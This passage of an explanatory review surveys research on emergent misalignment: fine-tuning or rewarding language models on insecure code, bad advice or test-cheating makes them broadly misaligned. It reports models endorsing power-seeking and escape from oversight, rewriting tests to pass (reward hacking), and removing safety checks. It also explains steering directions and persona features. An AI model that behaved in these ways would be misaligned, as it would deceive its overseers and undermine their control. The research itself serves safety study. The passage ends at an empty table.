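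The researchers also fine-tuned base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. When the dialogue format labelled the model "Assistant", models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58 percent of the time, against 2.6 percent for those trained on secure code. When the format labelled it "User_2", the rates were 5.6 and 1.6 percent. The spread of misalignment therefore depended heavily on the role the model was speaking in.

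Betley and colleagues tested whether the model had merely stopped refusing harmful requests by comparing it with models trained on jailbreak data, which teaches compliance with such requests. They concluded that emergent misalignment is something different. They could not reproduce the effect by putting the training examples in the prompt, which suggests that it requires updates to the weights and not just exposure to bad code. They also ran a control in which the user asks for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and a version in which the misalignment appears only when a trigger is present.

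### Bad advice and smaller models

Insecure code is an awkward training set for studying emergent misalignment because models trained on it often answer in code or ramble. In Drake and Eberstadt's replication, 4.8 percent of all answers were misaligned, compared with 6.6 percent of coherent answers, which means more than a quarter of the answers were too incoherent to count.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner (not the Turner who wrote the essay on reward), Anna Soligo and colleagues tried to produce the effect more cleanly. "Model organisms" is a term from biology, where researchers study simple creatures such as fruit flies because a process is easy to see in them. The team trained on ordinary prose instead of code, using sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They also showed that a very small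 change to a network is enough. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer, and an add-on of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to produce the effect.

The broadest early extension was *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and career development. For each question they also generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set three times with different random seeds. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car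 advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

This result is harder to dismiss than the original because Wang and colleagues defined misalignment more narrowly. They counted only malicious intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power alone did not count. They used 44 test questions, replaced incoherent answers with new samples, and read a selection of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

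The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. The grading may explain part of this difference, because models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd replies, which the grading rules class as incoherent. Both kinds of wrong advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

The loss of refusal training can't fully explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues ran the same experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7 percent on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow failings. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model was after fine-tuning.

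Small open models can show the effect strongly too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a model with seven billion weights, gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong car, career or education advice, it gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time. The rate varied greatly among the 44 test questions. It was highest for questions about safety and harm, and lower for questions about the model's worldview or everyday relationships. Questions about safety overlap more with bad advice than questions about friendship do.

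Language models wrote most of these training sets, so the texts might carry hidden traces of those models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) therefore used human answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. They took the most upvoted and the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The effect can therefore occur without machine-written text, although it is odd that the upvoted answers caused any misalignment.

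### How far the rates depend on the judge

A misalignment rate depends on the judge and cut-offs used to score the answers. In *Position*, a critique of research on humanlike failures in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers in different ways to see how much the rate changed.

For a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 27 percent if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as acceptable and 42 percent if it counted as misaligned. Judges tend to give round scores, so many answers get exactly 30. For a model trained on unusual tastes in art and music, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and on how a score of 30 was counted. Averaging over all the judge's likely scores, instead of using only the most likely one, gave 33 percent for the legal model however a 30 was counted, but it did not remove the differences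 between judges.

Gupta and colleagues also object to the usual instructions for the judge, which open with a concern that the model might be harmful and so may lead to harsher scores. They add that many studies use about fifty test questions, sometimes fewer than ten, so the results depend on which questions the researchers happened to choose.

These criticisms make it pointless to compare a rate of 5 percent in one paper with 8 percent in another. They matter much less when comparing two models that the same judge scored in the same way, such as one trained on wrong car advice and one trained on correct car advice. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results under fifteen combinations of cut-offs, and the ordering of the models hardly changed. The average size of the effect varied by 3 to 12 percent for every model with an effect worth measuring. Their two judges, from different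 companies, ranked the models identically. However, agreement with human graders was only moderate, and it was weakest on deception and on questions about weapons of mass destruction.

### Harmful dispositions or a damaged model

Fine-tuning on strange data can also damage a model. If the model forgets facts or loses track of questions, a judge will score some of its wrong answers as harmful even though it has developed no disposition towards harm. EMERGE, a benchmark built by Domingues and colleagues, separates this kind of damage from a harmful disposition.

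The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful training sets, for 104 combinations. Twelve of the sets have a matched control with the same questions but good answers. The tests contain 3,202 items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Before scoring a model, the researchers removed every item on the subject of its training, so a model trained on insecure code was not asked to write malware. They measured general ability separately with science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following exercises.

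For each behaviour they computed a shift:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. This puts behaviours that were already common on the same scale as rare ones. The table gives each model's shift, averaged over the behaviours and the thirteen harmful sets, along with the changes in general ability and in the share of coherent answers.

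| Model | Average shift | Coherent answers (points) | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

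Some of the changes behind these averages are large. One group of items measures agreement with statements in favour of AI seeking power or escaping human oversight. Llama-3.3-70B almost never endorsed these statements before fine-tuning, but did so about 35 percent of the time afterwards.

Across all the models, the average shift was 0.233 for the harmful sets and −0.023 for the controls. The harmful sets lowered the models' general ability by 1.4 points on average and the controls raised it by 0.1, a gap too small to account for the difference in behaviour. A less able model might make more mistakes on deception, discrimination, false statements and flattery, but the shifts on these correlated only weakly with lost ability. Ministral's result is doubtful because it had both the largest shift and the largest loss of ability, so part of the shift may come from that loss.

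Coherence fell more sharply, and the score excludes incoherent answers, so the shifts for some models rest on fewer answers than before, which may be unrepresentative. When the researchers restricted the calculation to test items they could score both before and after fine-tuning, the results agreed almost perfectly with the original ones.

In this benchmark, the original insecure-code set produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made standard. It did shift discrimination by 0.18, but the dramatic answers that made emergent misalignment famous did not appear. It is also the only set without a well-matched control, because the secure-code set shares fewer than 5 percent of its requests. Ministral shifted by 0.275 after training on *secure* code, while no other control exceeded 0.09, so some of what Ministral learned from insecure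 code may come from training on code of any kind. The evidence for broad misalignment in open models now comes mainly from training on bad advice and on sets written to show a trait such as malice or flattery. For insecure code, the strong evidence still comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Qwen3.8-27B, in the last row of the table, learned its training sets but hardly changed elsewhere. Its designers replaced the usual attention mechanism with another in 48 of its 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had less influence on the model because it did not modify the replacement. Gemma-4-31B, the other recent model, changed little except on deception. Model size did not predict susceptibility. These results show that shared weights alone do not guarantee that the effects of training will spread to other behaviour, as the algebra of overlap implied.

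Fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight standard questions can also differ in specific behaviours. Among pairs with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, and deception accounted for most of the largest differences. An agent or developer who tested for changes with only a few general questions could miss a large change in honesty.

### Unusual but harmless examples

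The matched controls contain ordinary good answers, so they do not test the effect of training data that are strange but harmless. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two such sets, reproducing experiments by other researchers. One set had 5,000 statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the other had 200 correct, helpful answers with a theme of excrement. On the eight standard questions, 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned after training on the first set and 4.5 percent after training on the second. For comparison, another group had found 4.0 percent after training on explicitly bad code, and the rate was under 10 percent for the smaller Llama and Gemma models in the model-organisms study after training on extreme-sports advice.

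If training on odd tastes and training on insecure code produce similar rates of misalignment in a small model, a rate of 5 percent is poor evidence that the model learned something specific from the malice in the data. Gupta and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, which could be weakened safety training, lost ability or something else. The objection hardly applies to the 40 percent found in OLMo, or to Wang and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers to the same questions.

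A critic of the theory of emergent misalignment can fairly say that training on harmless data also weakens a model's good conduct, so the effect isn't specific to bad examples. But this also makes it harder for an agent to protect its values through avoidance, because it would have to avoid even experiences that contain nothing wrong.

### Response length and the speed of repair

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raised a doubt about the data in *An Emergent Mirage*. Wang and colleagues had reported that a couple of hundred harmless examples could restore a misaligned GPT-4o. To test what happens over repeated cycles, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order.

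Misalignment rose steeply when the model first trained on risky advice. Forty examples of safe advice then brought it down, and in the next phase risky advice no longer seemed to raise it. It looked as if a little training on safe advice made a model permanently resistant to risky advice.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers rewrote the answers to a similar length, they could misalign the repaired model again. The earlier resistance had mostly come from the difference in length.

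Rao and colleagues accept that emergent misalignment exists but conclude that it is more brittle than earlier work implied. Their length result supports a narrower claim, because it explains only why the repair looked so fast and lasting. In the cycle that began with risky advice, the misalignment appeared before the model had seen any safe answers, so the length of those answers cannot have caused it. Rao and colleagues also did not find the abrupt change inside the network that the model-organisms study had linked to the onset of misalignment. This is a reason to be cautious about that explanation, but not about whether the behaviour is real.

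The fine-tuned model showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests. Its behaviour changed mostly on innocent questions.

### The training method and the rest of the data

The effect also depends on how much of the network the training can alter, which matters for any agent that learns continually. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network, and 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same examples, the rate was 0.3 percent. They suggest that the add-on lacks the capacity to learn a narrow skill precisely, so training settles on a broad change that fits the examples nearly as well, whereas the full network can learn the narrow skill. Training all the weights on bad medical advice, however, made about 24 percent of answers misaligned. The results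 come from one family of models, and some come from a single run, but they show that the same examples can cause broad misalignment or almost none, depending on how the network learns from them.

The other condition is what else the model is learning. Drake and Eberstadt cite Wang and colleagues' finding that insecure code had to make up about 75 percent of a mixture with correct code before GPT-4o became misaligned, while wrong health advice needed only about 25 percent. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of tools for explaining what goes on inside models, trained two small models on the three advice sets from the model-organisms study, each mixed half and half with ordinary conversations. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time, plus or minus 8 points. The researchers say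 the ordinary conversations suppressed the effect. If they are right, an agent whose bad experiences are scattered among thousands of decent ones is safer than a model trained only on bad advice, though the financial case shows that dilution doesn't always work.

### Examples that someone else chose

In every experiment so far, the researchers chose the training examples. The results show that weight updates from some situations can change a model's behaviour in situations it wasn't trained in, sometimes a great deal, but they don't show that an agent that chose its own situations would receive such updates.

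Ren and colleagues noted that text written by someone else often contains answers the model was unlikely to give, and that training pushes hardest on those. Suppose a model would write sabotaged code once in a thousand attempts. Each supplied example of sabotage then moves the score by the learning rate times 0.999 times the overlap. If the model instead learns from its own attempts, with a reward of 1 for sabotage and 0 for sound code, the average push per attempt is a thousand times smaller at the start, because the model rarely writes the sabotage. The difference shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common, so a slow start doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will stay rare. But an agent that rarely does something, and intends to keep it rare, has a protection that the fine-tuned models lacked.

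In the matched controls, the harmful and harmless runs used identical questions, and only the answers differed. Models trained on wrong answers became more harmful across the board, while models trained on good answers did not. An agent couldn't tell from a request for car advice that answering it might endanger its values, and avoiding such requests would mean avoiding its job. To protect its values, it would need to control which of its answers training strengthens, and a scoring rule that favours bad answers works directly against that. In the study that fine-tuned GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers it had produced itself, and it too became broadly misaligned.

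## What inside the network carries the change?

Fine-tuning on flawed code changed GPT-4o's answers about ruling the world, so some of the altered weights must affect both. The overlap formula measures the strength of this link but doesn't identify its cause. Researchers have looked for the link inside fine-tuned models and proposed several explanations, which differ on the unvisited situations in which an agent should expect its behaviour to change.

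### Comparing a model before and after

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers read this list and add to it. Much of what a model represents seems to correspond to directions in these activations, which researchers call features. For example, when a text is sarcastic, the activations may move along one direction.

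The simplest way to find a direction connected with misbehaviour is to collect harmful and harmless answers, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result also reflects any other difference between the two sets, such as tone.

A sparse autoencoder shows the change in more detail. This separate network learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up directions from a very large dictionary, using only a few at a time. People can name many of these directions, which are called features. Researchers then give the same questions to a model before and after fine-tuning and list the features whose activity rose most.

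A rise in a feature's activity doesn't show that the feature causes anything, so researchers also intervene on the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes its answer, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along that direction. If steering makes a well-behaved model misbehave and ablation makes a misaligned model behave well again, the direction helps cause the misbehaviour.

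### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations while the model processed part of its original training text. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, without any bad training, raised the model's misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature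 became more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, a level at which the test questions did not yet show any misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from human text, some of them nasty. Training on bad car advice strengthens a nasty character because doing so makes the bad advice more probable. The same character has views on crime and power, so the model becomes more likely to express those as well.

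However, no single feature reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. A model steered with the toxic persona feature recommended illegal acts 54 percent of the time but made no factual errors, while models fine-tuned on wrong advice made factual errors in 61 to 92 percent of the relevant tests. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of feature activation.

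The researchers also selected the ten features for their power to cause misalignment, which biases the method slightly towards its conclusion. A fairer test compares them with features chosen some other way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, while repeating the work on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent. From a list of the features that had shifted most, they chose about 30 per model by their meaning. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features picked at random from the same list. The random features caused misalignment in at most 0.2 percent of answers on average, against 2 to 5 percent for the chosen ones. The averages for the chosen features include many that had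 no effect. The most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Steering with it misaligned 62 percent of answers, a higher rate than any fine-tuning run produced.

The size of the shift in a feature's activity didn't predict how strongly the feature steered behaviour. Features that could cause misalignment also couldn't always be used to reverse it, since weakening the top features of two models failed to repair those models across all three subjects. Fine-tuning also suppressed features connected with refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant, so the model lost good habits as well as gaining a bad character.

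Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Zhang and colleagues used human-written chemistry answers that were already in question-and-answer form, and these caused some misalignment. It may be that training on stories about villains isn't enough, and a model must be trained to give bad answers as the assistant.

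### Was the persona there beforehand?

Wang and colleagues' explanation works only if the bad character existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any fine-tuning, the model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only who the model took to be speaking. These differences gave a direction for each of four subjects, one of them code, and the directions overlapped about 650 times more than random directions would.

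Nadaf fixed these directions in advance and removed them from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Removing them from a model that had already been fine-tuned on bad advice eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so they mattered more for forming the disposition than for expressing it.

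This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the model already had, but it comes from one author's work on one model. The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, cutting its success at the narrow task from 90 percent to zero. A model that cannot represent a reckless speaker may be unable to learn reckless answers on any subject, in which case the experiment doesn't explain why a narrow lesson spreads to other subjects.

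### A direction that transfers between models

To find the shared part of the change, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary chat model's activations made up to 50 percent of its answers misaligned.

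They then extracted a direction from a model that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice using nine rank-1 adapters. Removing this direction from that model reduced its misalignment rate from 11.25 percent to about 1 percent. Removing it from a different model, fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice using a much larger adapter, reduced the rate from 20.2 to 4.5 percent. The two models therefore depended on much the same internal direction, even though they were trained on different kinds of bad advice.

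The average-difference direction is only part of the mechanism. A single rank-1 adapter adds one direction that also causes misalignment, but its cosine similarity with the average-difference direction was only 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). In later layers, the changes the two directions caused had a similarity of 0.42, so the model seems to turn different inputs into partly the same result. This may help explain why Rao and colleagues found no consistent internal sign of the onset of misalignment.

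Of the nine adapters, six tracked misalignment in general and two tracked medical content. Steering with the six general adapters alone misaligned 52 percent of answers, none of them about medicine. The model had learned something specific to medicine as well as the general change.

Similar results hold for the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks produces weight updates with high cosine similarity, and that models interpolated between two such fine-tunes remain harmful. Updates from separate bad experiences can therefore add up in the shared weights, much as the updates from a hundred rooms did in the linear model.

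Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same components cause misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then examined its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each fine-tuned model, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 candidate heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models.

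Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model cut misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial one, and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports one. Replacing random heads' outputs in the same layers had much less effect. Transplanting the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another recovered 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred.

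These results are evidence against the idea that the three models misbehave through separate mechanisms that only look alike. But the generation and transplant tests used nine prompts, and the models all started from the same network. Haseeb and Tahir also say that heads can be interchangeable without performing identical computations.

The agreement weakens when the training data differ more. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 percent. Presenting the same training content as coding exercises instead of advice also produced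 about half as much misalignment. The single direction may therefore be specific to bad advice rather than common to bad conduct in general.

### Features that lie close together

Another explanation does not require a character. A network represents far more features than it has numbers in a layer, so it cannot give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Researchers call this superposition. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue that strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens features with similar directions.

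Their derivation starts by writing the activations h as a sum of feature directions e(j), each multiplied by the strength f(j) of that feature:

h ≈ Σj f(j) · e(j)

Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activations a distance c along the direction for insecure code:

Δh ≈ c · e(code)

The strength of any other feature j is the component of the activations along its own direction, so it changes by

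Δf(j) = e(j) · Δh ≈ c · (e(j) · e(code))

If the directions have length 1, the last factor is their cosine similarity. A toxic feature with similarity 0.2 to the insecure-code feature gains a fifth as much strength as that feature does, although no training example mentioned anything toxic. A feature at right angles gains nothing, and one that points the opposite way gets weaker. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that features end up close when they often occur together in the training text, as insecure coding practices and abusive language might in online forums.

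The result resembles the overlap formula, but it describes a push on the activations, while real training changes weights. Working through one layer shows what it leaves out. Let the layer multiply its input x by a table of weights. Training in situation A pushes the layer's output along e(A), and behaviour in situation B depends on the output's component along e(B). The gradients with respect to the weights then give

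K(B, A) = (e(B) · e(A)) × (x(B) · x(A))

The first factor, feature similarity, is the one Minegishi and colleagues derived. The second is how similar the layer's inputs are in the two situations. With a feature similarity of 0.2 and an input similarity of 0.5, the score at B moves a tenth as far as the score at A. If the input similarity is zero, the score at B doesn't move, however similar the features are.

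Minegishi and colleagues tested the account on five open models. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text, and measured how close the code features were to the toxic ones. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
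|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Insecure code lies closer to the toxic features in every model, and among the three Gemma models, misalignment falls as similarity falls. This relation doesn't hold across model families. Llama has the highest similarity but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss, whose similarity is only slightly more than half of Llama's. Similarity also doesn't explain why the smallest Gemma model gave misaligned answers more often after training on secure code than Llama did after training on insecure code.

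Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to clean a training set. They mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic features, which reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing half at random left 84, and letting a language model judge the examples by their content left 59, so the geometric filter worked only slightly better than the language model. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, because they never moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether the misalignment changed.

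### Which unvisited situations change

If training strengthens a character, the change should appear wherever the model speaks as that character, whatever the subject. The insecure-code experiments on base models fit this, since the speaker's label made so much difference. An agent would gain little by avoiding a subject, because it would speak as the same character on every other subject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also weakens the mechanisms that keep characters distinct. In that case, the other roles an agent plays would become less reliable too.

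If the cause is crowding among features, training also changes behaviour that depends on directions near the ones it strengthened. The affected situations may have no obvious connection to the ones the agent visited, and the agent could identify them only by inspecting its own activations. If each kind of bad experience instead worked through its own mechanism, each would have its own range of effects, and repairing the damage from one would do little to repair the damage from another. The evidence supports a mechanism shared across the advice sets and a partly separate one for code.

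Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each request, they measured how far its activations in the original model lay from the average activations of the training prompts. The closer a request lay to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, compared with about −0.07 in the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest, so individual requests probably follow the pattern more loosely.

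A model that had become evil should be about equally harmful at every distance. Li and colleagues tested this by instructing four original models to act evil. On average, harmfulness had almost no relation with distance (−0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned versions). Results varied widely, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, but the average suggests that fine-tuning is not the same as a global change of character.

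Zhang and colleagues found that the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more the two sets of activations shifted in the same directions afterwards, as the second factor in the layer formula would lead us to expect. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in how well the training shifts matched the test shifts, compared with 3 percent for overlap with random directions. At the last layer it accounted for only 26 percent. Harmful answers are harder to predict. A prompt's activations before fine-tuning explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in the scores afterwards.

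Nadaf came closest to measuring the overlap formula. For each prompt, he computed the inner product between the first training step and the gradient of a score for preferring misaligned answers. This predicted how far the prompt's score would move over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. But a first step on harmless conversation overlapped more with misalignment than a first step on insecure code did. The measurement showed in which unvisited situations behaviour would change easily, but gave little indication of whether a given experience would do harm.

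Small changes in wording also make harmful answers harder to predict. When Li and colleagues appended a few random tokens to the standard questions, the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance from the training data did not predict the variation. A direction fitted to the model's answers after its bad training predicted part of it, but an agent deciding whether to begin that training would not have that direction.

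A change may also spread further in a more competent agent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks spread over five domains, then made them misbehave in one. The better a model had learned a task beforehand, the more the misbehaviour spread to the same task in the other domains. Its untested explanation is that a model handles well-learned tasks with computations that many domains share, and poorly learned tasks with more local ones. If so, the agents best able to foresee which situations threaten their values would also have the most shared computations for ordinary training to change.

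## Does the same happen when a model is rewarded for its own behaviour?

Rewarding a model for its own behaviour and then checking how it behaves elsewhere tests the avoidance argument more closely than fine-tuning it on supplied answers. Researchers have run several such tests since 2025, and the results are less consistent than those from fine-tuning. These tests still don't match the argument exactly, because developers pick the tasks.

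### How a rare action becomes a common one

Reward can strengthen only what a model already does now and then, which is why the rare sabotage in the earlier example grew so slowly at first. The two-action agent gives an idea of how much time this buys. Suppose the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and the proper action earns 0, and that a rewarded shortcut raises the score by 0.1 when the agent was very unlikely to take it. If p is the current probability of the shortcut, a supplied demonstration raises the score by 0.1 · (1 − p). One of the agent's own attempts raises it on average by 0.1 · p · (1 − p), since most attempts contain no shortcut. Adding up these steps gives the approximate number of examples needed to bring the shortcut to 50 percent:

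| Starting probability | Supplied demonstrations | The agent's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 130 |
| 1% | 56 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10,100 |

An agent that would take the shortcut once in a million attempts would need about ten million of them. But the delay doesn't shrink the spillover once the shortcut has taken hold. In the linear model, the score in an unvisited situation moves by a fixed fraction of the movement in the visited one, however that movement came about. (Real demonstrations also carry wording and tone, which may spread in ways that a bare choice between two actions would not.)

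Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how much the starting probability matters in small open models. The models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file for its solution and another containing the test, and could edit both. It could solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that everything passed. The reward depended on the test, not on whether the model had solved the puzzle.

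Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated, before reinforcement learning, on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2 percent of them by cheating. The fine-tuned models still cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several then learned to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat.

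Rates of one in a thousand and one in a million both look like zero in an ordinary evaluation, but in the table the lower rate takes a thousand times longer to grow. The supplied examples also seem to have determined which cheat the model used. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks, while a smaller model that had found cheating on its own changed the target. Even an agent that chooses its actions carefully starts with probabilities shaped by other people's data.

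### Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct counterpart to the bad-advice experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on insecure code and on health, legal and car-maintenance questions. They gave o3-mini no wrong answers to copy, and a second language model graded each answer it wrote. The grader rewarded inaccurate answers in one version and accurate ones in the other.

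The models rewarded for inaccuracy became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. They also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the latest version of each that still gave fewer than 5 percent incoherent answers. The effect was smaller than with supplied examples. The chart of results runs to about 30 percent, whereas GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice in four fields scored between 56 and 71 percent. The models and stopping rules differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the training method alone.

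A reward gives the student only one number per answer, which is too little information to pass on another model's character. A sceptic could say that the student did absorb a bad character from the supplied wrong answers, because they were written by a model instructed to be wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it, which fits the evidence for pre-existing persona features. In their written reasoning, the models rewarded for wrong advice sometimes described themselves as someone other than ChatGPT, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

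The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of o3-mini without safety training, and it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Safety training made no such difference in the GPT-4o experiments, where the models learned from supplied examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it generates its own training data. If they are right, this supports the avoidance argument, since good starting dispositions would give such a model some protection. The protection was only partial, however, because the safety-trained model became misaligned too.

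Training rarely rewards a model for every wrong answer, and an agent that cared about accuracy would almost certainly notice if it did. A milder and more common fault is a scoring rule that usually works but sometimes rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to do this during reinforcement learning on programming problems. Its grader failed to catch changes to the tests, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80 percent of the time. A copy trained on similar problems with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. They made a similar pair by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 supplied solutions, which cheated for one model and did not for the other.

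All four models scored 0 percent on the 44 general questions. The researchers then tried three narrower tests. They asked the models questions that need a tool the models don't have, to see whether they would confidently answer anyway. They let the models remove a safety check that slows down their work. They also asked about events too recent for the models to know about. The table gives the percentage of bad responses.

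| Test | o3-mini, cheating | o3-mini, strict grader | GPT-4o, cheating examples | GPT-4o, honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
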